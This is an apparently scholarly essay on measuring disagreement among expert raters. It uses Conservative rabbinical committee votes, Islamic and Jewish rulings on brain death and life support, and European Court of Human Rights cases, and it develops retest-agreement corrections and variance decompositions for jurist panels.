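Members of the Jewish committee influence one another before they vote. At a retreat in March 2004, nine rabbis said they would write papers on homosexuality, and in 2005 the committee discussed nine drafts. By December 2006 some authors had combined their efforts. The Jewish Journal (2006) reports that the committee heard five papers and approved three. Dorff, Nevins and Reisner, who had each approached the question differently, spent two years on a joint text. A researcher who had asked all 25 rabbis for private rulings in 2004 would probably have found more positions than the final votes show.

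Deliberation could also explain some of the unanimity on new questions. If an author revises a draft until colleagues stop objecting, a vote of 18–0–0 is partly a result of those revisions. Drafts that never win enough support may not reach a vote.

Procedure can also keep positions off a list of approved papers. Two of the five papers in 2006 went further than the one by Dorff and colleagues. According to one, the biblical ban applies only to uncommitted relationships. In the other, Gordon Tucker argued that Judaism's ethical narratives should guide the law. A majority classified both papers as legislation rather than interpretation of existing law, and neither reached the threshold that this classification required. A list of approved papers therefore omits them, although both positions were part of the disagreement.

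The 2019 vote on the artificial intelligence paper was unanimous only among the 18 rabbis who voted. If the committee was at full strength, seven others did not vote, and their views are unknown. Had all seven voted against the paper, which is unlikely, the share of pairs that agreed would have been 58% instead of 100%.

Membership can also change because of a dispute. Roth, Levy, Mayer Rabinowitz and Joseph Prouser resigned after the 2006 votes. All four had supported Roth's paper and opposed the one by Dorff and colleagues. When opponents leave, the remaining members may agree more on later questions even if no one has changed their mind. Only five of the 18 rabbis who voted in 2019 had also voted in 2006, so the two results come from largely different panels.

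The most serious gap is at level 1, because the committee takes up questions that rabbis send it, and rabbis don't need rulings on settled questions such as whether Jews may eat pork. Those questions come to a vote mainly when someone wants to change the answer, as in 2006, so votes on old law overstate how much rabbis disagree about old law in general. New questions can reach the agenda because they are new, even when the answer is easy, as roughly happened with masks. Both effects hide any tendency for rabbis to agree less on newer questions.

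### How to code the full archive

Seven questions are a small part of the record. The Rabbinical Assembly's public database has 410 entries, each with a title, authors, year and subject code but no vote count. A researcher would have to take the counts from the papers, where they usually appear at the top of the first page.

Entries first have to be grouped by question, because counting each one separately would give too much weight to the subjects on which rabbis wrote most. Electric cars have four entries: the two papers, a comparison their authors wrote together, and the opinion by Dorff and Barton. Another Rabbinical Assembly list, of papers on civil law and related subjects, has five entries from 2001 on whether women may testify: two papers, two concurrences and a dissent.

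An assistant should then remove the votes, names and attached opinions. Two coders can use texts published before the vote to grade each question for dispute, distance and difficulty. They can also record whether the paper would change what people do, which would help test whether the vote on artificial intelligence was unanimous because the paper would change little in practice.

Where the committee voted on rival papers, each rabbi's votes can be combined into one position. In 2006, 12 rabbis voted only for the paper by Dorff and colleagues, 12 voted only for Roth's, and one voted for both. By this measure, 44% of pairs of rabbis took the same position, which describes the split better than separate figures for each paper. Rabbis who abstained on every paper should be a separate category.

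Attached opinions would reveal some disagreement that is missing from the counts. For a 2025 paper on ethical investing, the list shows two concurrences with a total of 14 signatures and a dissent with two. One rabbi signed both a concurrence and the dissent. A researcher could count the members who accepted a paper's ruling but wrote separately about its reasons, and check whether this happens more often on new cases.

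The mixed-effects model for pairs of raters would then suit these data. Many rabbis serve for years, so the model could compare how the same people vote on old and new questions, as the ten-rabbi comparison does for a single pair of votes. It could not account for settled questions that nobody sent to the committee, so the safest comparison would be between new cases with a disputed precedent and new cases with an undisputed one.

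## Why do qualified experts diverge when precedent runs out?

A jurist who rules on a new case has to describe the facts, choose an older ruling to extend, work out the reason behind that ruling, weigh harm and necessity, and decide whose authority counts. Competent jurists can disagree at each of these steps. Brain death is a useful example because Muslim councils have issued conflicting rulings on it, and one council also published the debate behind its decision.

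Brain death is the permanent loss of all brain function in a patient whose heart still beats because a ventilator supplies oxygen. Before ventilators, breathing, heartbeat and brain function all stopped within minutes of one another, so earlier jurists did not need to decide which one determined death.

### The Amman and Makkah rulings

In October 1986 the jurists of what is now the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation met in Amman. Their resolution, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Life-Support Equipment* (1986), lists two signs of death, either of which is enough to establish it. A year later the jurists of the Muslim World League met in Makkah, reviewed the Amman resolution and reached a different conclusion. The Arabic text of their decree appears in IslamOnline's *رفع أجهزة الإنعاش عن الميت إكلينيكيا* (roughly, "removing life support from the clinically dead").

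| Question | Amman, 1986 | Makkah, 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| When may doctors remove life support? | When they confirm that all brain activity has ended irreversibly and the brain has begun to disintegrate | When three specialists confirm that all brain function has ended irreversibly |
| When is the patient legally dead? | At that point, or when heart and breathing stop irreversibly | Only when heart and breathing stop completely after the removal |

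Both councils let doctors switch off the ventilator, but they disagree about whether the patient is legally dead before the heart stops. Suppose doctors declare a man brain-dead on Monday, his son dies on Tuesday, and the man's heart stops on Wednesday after they remove the ventilator. In Islamic law an heir must outlive the person he inherits from. Under the Amman ruling the father died first, so the son inherits from him, while under the Makkah decree the son died first, so the father inherits.

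The same difference affects organ donation. Grundmann (2004) notes in *Shari`ah, Brain Death, and Organ Transplantation* that surgeons who follow the Makkah decree cannot take organs on the basis of brain death, because the patient still counts as alive.

Neither text includes the reasoning behind it, but the Amman academy published its debate. In Grundmann's account, most of the jurists struggled to call anyone dead while the heart was beating, even if a machine kept it beating. The doctors replied that they could diagnose brain death exactly and that the brain decays rapidly afterwards, and a majority accepted this. Some jurists had proposed a compromise in which doctors could switch off the machine but the legal consequences of death would wait until the heart stopped. The Makkah council later took this position.

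The League did not publish its deliberations, so readers can only infer its grounds. IslamOnline introduces the decree with the argument that real death comes when the soul leaves the body, and that the patient keeps the legal protection of the living until then.

### Where the arguments part

Jurists considering brain death had trouble establishing the medical facts before they reached the legal question. In *Life-Support Equipment* (1985), the International Islamic Fiqh Academy postponed its decision because several aspects remained unclear, and asked its staff to summarize the medical studies. Kuwait's ministry of religious endowments had agreed in 1981 that doctors could switch off a ventilator after brain death, but it withdrew its approval three years later because too many questions remained about the reliability of the diagnosis.

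The Amman ruling didn't end this problem. Doctors disagree about whether brain death should mean the loss of the whole brain, of the brain stem, or of the higher parts that support thought. According to Padela, Shanawani and Arozullah (2011), in *Medical Experts & Islamic Scholars Deliberating over Brain Death*, the doctors who advised the academy unanimously backed the brain-stem test. The jurists required more, including evidence that the brain had begun to degenerate. Checking for this would take a tissue sample, and no hospital protocol does it. Rady and Verheijde (2012), who oppose treating brain death as death, cite research in *Brain-Dead Patients are not Cadavers* in which 60% of donors declared brain-dead had a normal or only slightly damaged brain stem. Hussain (2022) writes that the academy's definition doesn't match medical practice anywhere in the world.

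Two jurists who both accept the Amman ruling could therefore disagree about the same patient. One might trust the hospital's diagnosis, while the other wants evidence that the brain has started to disintegrate. They may also be reading different versions of the ruling's conditions. The academy's own English text uses "all brain activity", but Padela and colleagues discuss a version with "all vital functions" and ask who decides which functions are vital.

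Jurists also choose different precedents. The Mufti of Federal Territory's Office in Malaysia sets out both sides in *Is Brain Death Considered as Dead?* before accepting brain death as death. Opponents cite the Qur'anic story of the Companions of the Cave, whom God put to sleep for years and then woke, as evidence that a person without any senses can be alive. They also cite the legal maxim that doubt does not remove certainty, because the patient was certainly alive and a beating heart leaves his death in doubt. Supporters cite the case of the Caliph Umar. After an assassin stabbed him, the milk he drank ran out of his wound, so the people around him realised he would die and stopped treating him.

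None of these precedents closely resembles brain death. The sleepers woke by a miracle. Umar was still conscious and arranged his succession, so his story supports ending treatment more than it supports declaring the patient dead. Other jurists compare a brain-dead patient to a decapitated person, but Padela and colleagues object that parts of a brain-dead patient's brain may still be working.

The reason behind the older rulings is even harder to determine. Muslim jurists agree that a person dies when the soul leaves the body, but scripture contains no method for detecting this. The traditional signs, such as the end of breathing, could be what death consists of, or just the best evidence anyone had before ventilators. In *Can Neuroscience Aid in Establishing an Islamic View of Death*, Ali describes how the jurist Muhammad Nu'aim Yasin chose the second reading. Yasin matched the functions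 medieval scholars gave to the soul with those neuroscientists give to the brain, and concluded that brain death can be treated as the moment the soul departs. A jurist who thinks nobody can trace the soul through physiology has no reason to accept this conclusion.

*An explanation and analysis of how world religions formulate their ethical decisions* (Setta and Shemie, 2015) reports a similar division among Orthodox rabbis. The eleventh-century commentator Rashi discussed a person trapped under a collapsed building on the Sabbath, whose rescuers should uncover the victim's nose and stop digging if there is no breath. Rabbi Moshe Feinstein took this to mean that breath is the test, so a patient who cannot breathe unaided is dead. Those who agree compare the heartbeat to the twitching of a newt's severed tail. Rabbi J. David Bleich draws on the same commentaries but points to a line that also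 mentions the pulse, and he denies that a steady heartbeat resembles a spasm.

Experts also consider harm. In Amman the doctors spoke of the patients whom transplants could save, the shortage of intensive-care beds and the strain on families. Some jurists suspected that doctors who wanted organs would diagnose death too loosely. *The moral code in Islam and organ donation in Western countries* describes a 2012 seminar in Riyadh at which a speaker named Kasule argued that preventing harm to the donor takes precedence over benefiting the recipient. But a jurist who thinks the donor is already dead can accept this rule and still approve the transplant.

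Finally, experts disagree about who should decide. Bleich thinks doctors can describe the state of a body but have no authority to define death. M. M. al-Salami, a former mufti of Tunisia, argued at Amman that jurists should keep revising their view of death as medical knowledge grows. The Malaysian office leaves the finding to two specialists. In 2011 the Rabbinical Council of America, an Orthodox body, took no side and told its members to decide for themselves.

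### Agreement on the answer, disagreement on the reasons

In *Islamic ethical perspectives on life-sustaining treatments*, Ghaly (2022) observes that the Amman and Makkah councils and a Kuwaiti medical organisation all allowed doctors to switch off a brain-dead patient's ventilator, but for different reasons. Some jurists thought there was no life left to sustain. Others thought the patient was alive but dying, with no way back to what classical jurists called "stable life". If researchers asked a panel only whether doctors may switch off the ventilator, the panel would look united.

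A review of English-language rulings on life support shows the same pattern. *When can Muslims withdraw or withhold life support?* (Mohiuddin, Suleman and colleagues, 2020) found 16 rulings, eight by individual jurists and eight by councils. All but one allowed doctors to stop or withhold some treatment. If each ruling were a vote, 88% of pairs of rulings would agree.

But the conditions vary widely. Depending on the ruling, treatment may stop when it is useless, when death is inevitable, when the brain can no longer perceive, or when pain keeps growing and only a miracle could bring recovery. The Islamic Fiqh Academy of India also lets relatives ask for the removal of a ventilator they cannot afford, even if the doctors are still hopeful. Most rulings leave doctors to judge whether the medical conditions apply. Some allow doctors to stop a ventilator but not food, water or pain relief.

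The jurists weren't all answering the same question. Hani al-Jubayr, the one who refused, had been asked about a terminally ill patient in great pain who wanted to die. A South African seminary allowed doctors to withhold treatment but left open whether they may remove a ventilator. The 16 rulings also weren't independent. Yusuf al-Qaradawi appears both as an individual and as chair of the European Council for Fatwa and Research, and Ebrahim Desai issued his own ruling and has led the fatwa departments of two of the other bodies.

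Summaries can also merge questions that jurists kept apart. The Malaysian office lists Jad al-Haqq, a former head of al-Azhar in Cairo, among those who deny that brain death is death and therefore forbid switching off the machine. Mohiuddin and colleagues record that he allowed switching it off for the terminally ill. But they wrongly write that the Amman council, like the Makkah council, waits for the heart to stop before pronouncing death.

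Orthodox Jewish authorities almost all tell people not to switch electrical devices on or off on the Sabbath, but they disagree about why. Many treat the glowing filament in an old-fashioned light bulb as a fire, which the Bible forbids kindling on the Sabbath, but that reasoning doesn't cover devices without such a filament, such as an electric fan. Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz, known as the Hazon Ish, argued that completing a circuit is a form of building, which is also a biblical prohibition. Yitzchak Schmelkes, a nineteenth-century rabbi, compared introducing electric current to adding a new scent to clothing, which the rabbis of the Talmud had forbidden. Shlomo Zalman Auerbach rejected both the building and scent arguments but still upheld the established practice of not using electricity.

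Suppose six rabbis sit on a panel, two following each of these three authorities. All six rule that a healthy person may not switch on a fan, so all 15 pairs of rabbis agree on the ruling, but only three pairs (20%) give the same reason. If the fan is for someone who is ill but not in danger, the panel may split, because rabbinic prohibitions are relaxed for illness more readily than biblical ones. A study should therefore ask raters for their reasons as well as their rulings, and include pairs of questions on which different reasons lead to different rulings.

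### When a new case need not divide experts

A strong general principle can settle a case that no earlier jurist considered. Orthodox rabbis agree that saving a life overrides the Sabbath, so they would let a doctor use any machine, however new, on a patient whose life is in danger. The Conservative committee's unanimous vote on COVID-19 measures rested on the same duty to save life. Muslim jurists have a similar principle, and the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Medical Treatments* (1992) names the preservation of life as one of the universal objectives of Islamic law.

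Experts who share a principle reach the same ruling only if they agree on how it applies to the facts. In the dispute over life support, both sides want to protect life. Ghaly describes a minority of scholars who oppose withdrawing it because they regard brain-dead patients as alive and believe that God can reverse any condition. The majority answer that treatment at this stage prolongs dying and adds to the patient's suffering.

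A close analogy can also prevent disagreement. Wine is the only alcoholic drink that the Qur'an mentions, but jurists extended its prohibition to others by analogy, as *Islamic medical jurisprudence* notes. Agreement still took time, since early Hanafis allowed small amounts of some drinks not made from grapes.

Experts may also agree because most of them follow one prominent ruling. Grundmann finds that the Amman decision dominated the later debate and that national bodies repeated it, while even media linked to the Muslim World League ignored the Makkah decree. Hussain reports that the European Council for Fatwa and Research ratified the Amman ruling in 2000. *When is a Patient Considered Dead* (1988), by Jordan's official fatwa board, the Iftaa' Board, lists signs of death and opens much like the Amman text. In a later resolution, the Iftaa' Board (2017) explained that its 1988 decision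 had adopted the theme of an existing decision.

The rulings from Jordan and the European Council accepting brain death are closer to endorsements of the Amman ruling than to independent votes. A jurist can have good reasons to defer to a large council, such as its access to medical advice, and believers may benefit from a single answer. But the endorsements are weak evidence of whether the question was easy.

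Deference to earlier rulings can greatly raise measured agreement. If twelve jurists judge a new case on their own and split six to six, 45% of pairs agree. If eight of them instead follow a well-known council that permits the act, and the other four split evenly, the panel divides ten to two and 70% of pairs agree, although the question is no clearer. Researchers should therefore ask jurists whether they knew of an earlier ruling and relied on it, and should include some new cases on which no major council has ruled.

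A prominent ruling does not always end the argument either. The Makkah council knew of the Amman resolution but still departed from it. When the Amman academy next discussed organ transplants, in 1988, Muhammad al-Bar claimed that Muslim scholars had reached a consensus on brain death. Others disputed this and repeated their objections.

### A comparison with judges in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights faced a related question in *Lambert and Others v. France* (2015). A road accident in 2008 had left Vincent Lambert with severe brain damage. His doctors decided to stop the artificial feeding that kept him alive, and France's highest administrative court allowed it. His parents argued that this would violate his right to life. The European judges ruled against them by 12 votes to 5, so 56% of pairs of judges voted alike.

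The majority noted that European states had no consensus on ending such treatment, and left France some freedom to decide. The five dissenters stressed that Lambert was not brain-dead and could breathe on his own, and regarded food and water as basic care. Some of the muftis in Mohiuddin and colleagues' review make nearly the same distinction, allowing doctors to stop a ventilator but not feeding.

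These judges applied the same treaty to the same facts, so differences between schools or in the wording of the question can't explain the split. They disagreed about how to describe the patient, whether feeding counts as treatment, and who should decide, much as the jurists did over brain death. But a new question doesn't always divide the court. In *Pretty v. the United Kingdom* (2002), its first judgment on assisted suicide, seven judges held unanimously that the right to life does not include a right to die.

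The comparison is more useful for understanding the kinds of disagreement than their frequency. *Lambert* came before the Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges that takes the court's most difficult cases, so its votes overstate how often judges disagree. The judges also deliberated together before they voted, as the rabbis on the Conservative committee do. And they had to decide whether France had broken the treaty, not whether the doctors were right to stop feeding Lambert. A judge could think the doctors were wrong and still vote for France, so the 12–5 result doesn't show how many of the 17 would have kept Lambert alive if the choice had been theirs.

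## How much disagreement is inconsistency in the raters themselves?

The jurists and judges who divided over life support had debated the question at length, so their disagreement was clearly deliberate. A researcher can tell much less from a list of ratings. Suppose seven of ten jurists answer that an act is permitted and three that it is forbidden. Those three may really think it is forbidden. Or all ten may think it is permitted, but the question is so confusing that each has a 30% chance of ticking the wrong box, which would also produce a seven-to-three split on average.

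Asking the same ten jurists again a few weeks later would help distinguish minority views from slips. If three of them hold a minority view, the same three will say "forbidden" again. If all the dissent came from slips, on average only one of the three will repeat it, and a couple of the others will probably slip.

### How to ask the same question twice

Retest agreement is how often a rater gives the same answer when asked about the same item again later. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that, unlike comparing raters with an expert, this check can't be affected by differences of opinion between people, because both answers come from the same person.

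Asking raters the same question twice only measures their consistency if they think it through again. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, had 72 fingerprint examiners each repeat 25 comparisons they had made about seven months earlier, without telling them that these were repeats. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, changed the characters' names in their moral dilemmas so that people would be less likely to recognise the dilemmas a week later. In the study described in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters compared pairs of AI responses and saw some pairs again with the two responses in reverse order.

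A study of jurists can combine these precautions by shuffling the items, mixing them with new ones, changing incidental details such as names and places, and hiding the jurists' first answers from them. The changes to the details should be very small, and the coders who graded the items should confirm that the new version has the same dispute and distance scores. Leaving half of the repeated items unchanged would show whether the rewording itself changed any answers.

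It is harder to decide how long to wait before asking jurists the same question again. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves. Most of those that gave enough detail had repeated the items in the same session, when raters may still remember their answers. Two of the 56 tested different intervals, and both found that consistency fell as the interval grew. A mufti will probably remember an unusual new case for longer than a routine question about prayer, so six to ten weeks seems a sensible minimum. If the gap is much longer, jurists may have read a new council ruling in the meantime.

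### Correcting agreement for inconsistency

For items with two possible answers, a simple formula can estimate how often raters hold the same position underneath their slips.

Suppose each rater has a position on every item but gives the opposite answer with probability e. This error rate is the same for every rater, item and position, and each slip is independent of the others. A rater's two answers then match if both are accurate or both are slips, so retest agreement is

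r = (1 − e)² + e²

Two raters who hold the same position match equally often, for the same reason. Two raters who hold opposite positions match only if exactly one of them slips, which has probability 2e(1 − e), or 1 − r. If q is the share of items on which two raters hold the same position, their observed agreement is

A = qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)

Solving for q gives

q = (A − (1 − r)) / (2r − 1)

For a larger panel, A and q are averages over all pairs of raters. The table shows the formula's results when raters agree on 66% of items.

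| Retest agreement (r) | Chance of a slip (e) | Same underlying position (q) | Real differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0% | 0.66 | 34% of items |
| 0.90 | 5% | 0.70 | 30% |
| 0.80 | 11% | 0.77 | 23% |
| 0.70 | 18% | 0.90 | 10% |

The same 66% can therefore mean that jurists really differ on 30% of items or on only 10%, depending on how consistent they are.

A study needs a separate retest figure for each level of settledness, because jurists may be less consistent in their own answers on new cases than on settled questions. Suppose agreement between jurists falls from 90% on settled questions to 66% on new cases, and a jurist asked a settled question twice gives the same answer 95% of the time. After correcting for that inconsistency, jurists hold the same position on 94% of settled questions. If retest agreement on new cases is 90%, the corrected figure falls to 70%. If retest agreement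 is 70%, the corrected figure falls only to 90%, and most of the apparent decline comes from jurists who are unsure of their own answers.

Estimating q also requires enough repeated answers. When r is 0.90, an error of 0.05 in measuring it still leaves q between 0.68 and 0.73. When r is 0.70, the same error can put q anywhere from 0.82 to an impossible 1.03. Measuring an r of 0.70 to within 0.05 takes about 320 repeated answers if they are all independent, and more if they are not. Twelve jurists could supply 320 by each answering 27 items twice at each level. At ten minutes an item, the second round would take each jurist four and a half hours per level.

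### An example with crowdworkers

Abercrombie and colleagues also ran an experiment that produced both figures the formula needs. For each of four tasks, they chose 50 short texts that earlier raters had disagreed about and paid online workers to label them. Two weeks later they invited the workers back to label the same texts, and 16 completed everything. On average, a worker repeated the earlier answer 74.2% of the time, and two different workers agreed 66.7% of the time, so workers disagreed with themselves about three-quarters as often as with each other.

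Two of the tasks had only two possible answers. In one, workers decided whether a text was offensive, and in the other, whether a word or phrase referred to something.

| Task | Agreement between workers | Retest agreement | Same underlying position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive or not | 68.3% | 74.4% | 0.88 |
| Refers to something or not | 76.2% | 80.5% | 0.93 |

The last column applies the formula to the published averages. On the offensiveness task, workers disagreed 32% of the time, but the formula gives an estimate of only about 12% for real differences. That is surprisingly low for a task people usually regard as a matter of opinion. Sixteen crowdworkers with nothing at stake are a poor guide to jurists, though, and some of the inconsistency may be inattention.

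The experiment also tested a proposal by Abercrombie and colleagues that items are subjective if people disagree with each other but not with themselves, and ambiguous or difficult if they do both. Two researchers read the items and labelled each as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They hardly agreed on three of the four tasks (kappa between 0.02 and 0.26), and the labels they settled on had no clear relation to the raters' measured consistency. A panel of editors would probably still need a retest to tell which disagreements are real, because reading the questions isn't enough.

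### What breaks the formula

Memory can make raters look more consistent than they are. Suppose retest agreement would be 0.70 if raters considered each question afresh, but they remember and repeat half of their earlier answers. Measured retest agreement would then be 0.85. If agreement between raters is 0.66, the formula gives a q of 0.73 instead of the correct 0.90, so it counts many slips as real legal disagreement.

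Unequal error rates matter most when they vary between items. For example, half the items might be easy, with a retest agreement of 0.95 and raters holding the same position on 90% of them. The other half might be hard, with a retest agreement of 0.65 and raters holding the same position on only 50%. The true overall q is then 0.70, but putting the averages into the formula gives 0.80, because the formula gives more weight to items with stable answers. If jurists are least consistent on the questions that really divide them, as seems likely, a single calculation for the whole test will understate their differences.

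Differences in consistency between raters distort the estimate less. If one rater's retest agreement is 0.98 and the other's is 0.70, the formula can use the geometric mean of their two values of 2r − 1. With 66% agreement between the raters, this gives a q of 0.76, compared with 0.74 from averaging the two retest figures.

Slips may also go mostly in one direction. A cautious jurist might write "forbidden" for an act he thinks is permitted and never make the opposite mistake. Suppose jurists do this for one in five of the acts they think are permitted, and the true q is 0.70. The formula gives 0.58 if they think all the acts they agree about are permitted, and 0.79 if they think all those acts are forbidden. Researchers should therefore check whether answers change equally often in both directions between rounds.

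Raters also repeat some of their errors. The examiners whom Ulery and colleagues retested had originally wrongly concluded that prints didn't match in about 9% of comparisons of prints from the same finger. They repeated 30% of these errors in the retest, but would have repeated only about 9% if errors were independent and equally likely on every comparison. An examiner can misjudge a difficult pair of prints twice, and a mufti can presumably do the same with an ambiguous legal question.

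Real changes of mind have the opposite effect to memory. If r would otherwise be 0.90 but each jurist changes position on a tenth of the items between rounds, measured retest agreement drops to 0.82. The formula's estimate of q then rises from 0.70 to 0.75, because it counts these changes as careless errors.

Raters can also learn from the task itself. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, asked 25 people to identify manipulation techniques in dialogues aimed at teenagers. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, then the first 30 again. The experts, who were psychologists and communication specialists, listed an average of 2.3 consequences of the manipulation per dialogue in the first round and 3.3 in the last, so some of their inconsistency between rounds was apparently improvement. Jurists should therefore do some practice items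 before the first round that counts.

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their second scores correlated more strongly with each other than each rater's did with their own first scores. The formula fails here because it gives a q above 1 whenever A is higher than r. The raters' understanding of the scale may have changed between rounds. The set also included many texts they had first scored very differently, and extreme differences tend to shrink on a second measurement by chance alone. Researchers should therefore choose the repeated items at random before they look at the first answers.

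### Using a third round to detect changes of mind

A third round can separate reconsideration from noise. If answers vary only by chance, a rater's first and third answers should match as often as the first and second. Lasting changes of mind accumulate, so the first and third answers should match less often. (Fading memory can produce the same pattern, which is another reason to start with a long gap.)

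Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did something similar with moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save five. After exclusions, 288 people from Britain and the United States rated six dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then rated them again six to eight days later. About half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed from one side of the scale to the other. In the dilemma with the most reversals, one person in five switched sides.

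After another week, 241 of the participants rated the dilemmas a third time. Someone who had switched sides on a dilemma between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of switching on it in the third as someone who had not. We would expect this if the first switch was mostly noise, since a person who slips once will usually return to the original answer. Only 16% of participants said thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and this group accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals.

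Jurists may have good reasons for changing their answers. A mufti who reads a medical report between rounds and revises a ruling on brain death is doing his job properly. Researchers should therefore ask anyone whose answer changes why it changed, but only after the last round, because asking earlier would reveal that the item was a repeat.

### How consistent are experts?

Expertise seems to help, but how much depends on the task. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024), an instructor and several students marked the same written answers twice, and the instructor was more consistent than any of the students. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) had one expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment with one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "return". *Correction as Annotation*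 (2026) compares the grammatical labels its author gave to phrases that happened to recur in medieval Latin documents.

| Study | Experts | Time between ratings | Agreement with their own earlier ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Correction as Annotation* | One specialist in Latin | Weeks or months | 99.3% for parts of speech |
| Ulery and colleagues | 72 fingerprint examiners | About seven months | 90% for prints from the same finger, 86% for others |
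| *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders* | One instructor | About ten weeks | Weighted kappa 0.82 |
| Markiewicz and colleagues | Ten psychologists and communication specialists | About three weeks | Alpha 0.51 |
| Shvets | One reader of myths | Five weeks to ten months | Kappa 0.17 to 0.29 for labels |

The coefficients and percentages aren't directly comparable, but they range widely. The Latin specialist applied fixed grammatical rules to phrases that were the same or nearly the same, and the author calls the result an upper bound. The reader of myths had to interpret a story using seven undefined labels. That reader had invented the labels, so unfamiliarity can't explain why the answers changed. In two of the three myths, the reader tended to assign much the same sequence of functions each time but start them one step earlier or later. The reader may have had a fairly stable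 idea of the plot but not of where one label ends and the next begins. Jurists could have the same trouble with neighbouring categories such as "recommended" and "obligatory".

Experts in the same profession are also more consistent on some cases than on others. Fingerprint examiners repeated fewer of their decisions on comparisons they had called difficult, and the changes were concentrated on particular pairs of prints. Most of the changes were to "inconclusive", which suggests that jurists who waver on a new case may often move between a ruling and "no ruling yet". *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites earlier research in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of benign samples with abnormal cells.

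These results make it plausible that jurists are also less consistent on new cases than on settled ones. If so, raw agreement would exaggerate any growth in real disagreement. But legal experts may behave differently from pathologists, since they can look for a rule that covers the case. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) compares court decisions in pairs of similar cases. Most judges decided both cases the same way in 60% to 80% of the pairs they heard, while two different judges matched only slightly more often than chance. Because the cases were similar but not identical, some of the differences were probably justified, and judges would presumably be more consistent if they decided the same case twice.

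*From Citations to Contributions* (2026) reports that Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated its own scores for 50 research papers more reliably than human raters did. High consistency does not guarantee good judgement, however, because a model that gave the same wrong ruling every time would have perfect retest agreement.

### Dividing up the variation in graded marks

The correction formula doesn't apply to marks from 1 to 5, such as those in the reasoning task. For these, generalizability theory, a statistical framework from educational testing, separates the total variance of the marks by source.

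*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) popularised a similar division. Level noise is the difference between people's average judgements, as when one judge gives longer sentences than another. Pattern noise is the difference in how people respond to particular cases. Occasion noise is variation within one person, such as a doctor who decides differently in the morning and the afternoon.

The word "noise" suits religious law less well than it suits an insurance company that wants all its underwriters to charge the same price for the same risk. A Shafi'i and a Hanafi who respond differently to a question about touch are following their schools. For a panel of jurists, the pattern part should therefore be split into differences between schools and differences between jurists of the same school.

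The table lists what each part means, with invented variances for two panels whose members marked the same AI answers. Occasion effects shared by many marks are set to zero for now.

| Part of the variance | Meaning | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Everyone thinks some answers are better than others | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Rater | Some jurists give higher marks overall | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| School by item | Schools judge particular answers differently | 0.20 | 0.20 |
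| Rater by item, within school | A jurist has a lasting personal view of particular answers | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Residual | A mark changes from one occasion to the next for no lasting reason | 0.05 | 0.25 |

If each jurist marks each answer once, nobody can tell these panels apart. The last two parts can only be measured together, as 0.30, because an unusual mark could be a personal view or a slip, and there is no second mark from the same jurist on the same answer to compare it with. Recruiting more jurists doesn't help, since each would also give only one mark per answer.

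Having the jurists mark the same answers a second time separates the two parts. A jurist's lasting view of an answer affects both marks equally, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Half the average squared difference between the two marks therefore estimates the residual variance. The average squared difference would be 0.10 in Panel A and 0.50 in Panel B. Lasting views would then account for about 83% of the variance among jurists of the same school marking the same answer in Panel A (0.25 out of 0.30), and about 17% in Panel B.

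Researchers who study taste have used this design for years. *Warm, lively, rough?*, on the effects of artworks, explains that people must rate each work twice for researchers to separate private judgement from inconsistency. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* fits a model with terms for the judge, the artwork or face, the time of testing, and each pair of these factors. A study of jurists would add terms for legal school and for the interaction between school and item.

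If a council issues a ruling on organ donation between rating rounds, the whole panel may mark answers on that subject differently, which shows up as an item-by-occasion effect. A jurist who is in a severe mood on the second day produces a rater-by-occasion effect. Only the second effect is rater noise, because the panel had a good reason to change its marks on organ donation.

The rater part is also ambiguous, because a jurist who gives low marks to everything may have stricter standards or may just avoid the top of the scale. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* faces the same problem with listeners who rate voices, and counts only the rater-by-item part as evidence of personal judgement. That rule is sensible here too, since a jurist who marks every answer one point lower hasn't disagreed with anyone about which answers are better.

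The design needs at least two jurists from each school, and preferably more. With only one Maliki on the panel, a Maliki doctrine and that person's own opinion would look the same in every round. Variance estimates from small panels are also very uncertain, and their errors are skewed, so a bootstrap interval is better than a simple margin of error.

### Separating schools when the answers are rulings

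Rulings such as "permitted" and "forbidden" aren't scores on a scale, but researchers can make a similar division by applying the correction formula separately to pairs of jurists from the same school and pairs from different schools. For example, retest agreement might be 0.90 throughout, while same-school pairs agree on 82% of items and mixed pairs on 58%.

The formula gives a q of 0.90 for same-school pairs and 0.60 for mixed pairs, so jurists of the same school hold different positions on 10% of items and jurists of different schools on 40%. Most of the stable disagreement on this panel comes from differences between schools. If the same calculation on new cases gave 0.65 for both kinds of pair, that would suggest that school made no difference on those cases and that jurists were mostly following their own reasoning.

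A jurist who consistently disagrees with the others may still be mistaken. Someone who has misremembered a text for years will give the same wrong answer in every round, so researchers also have to ask consistent dissenters for their reasons.

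## Is a dissenting answer a legitimate legal position or a mistake?

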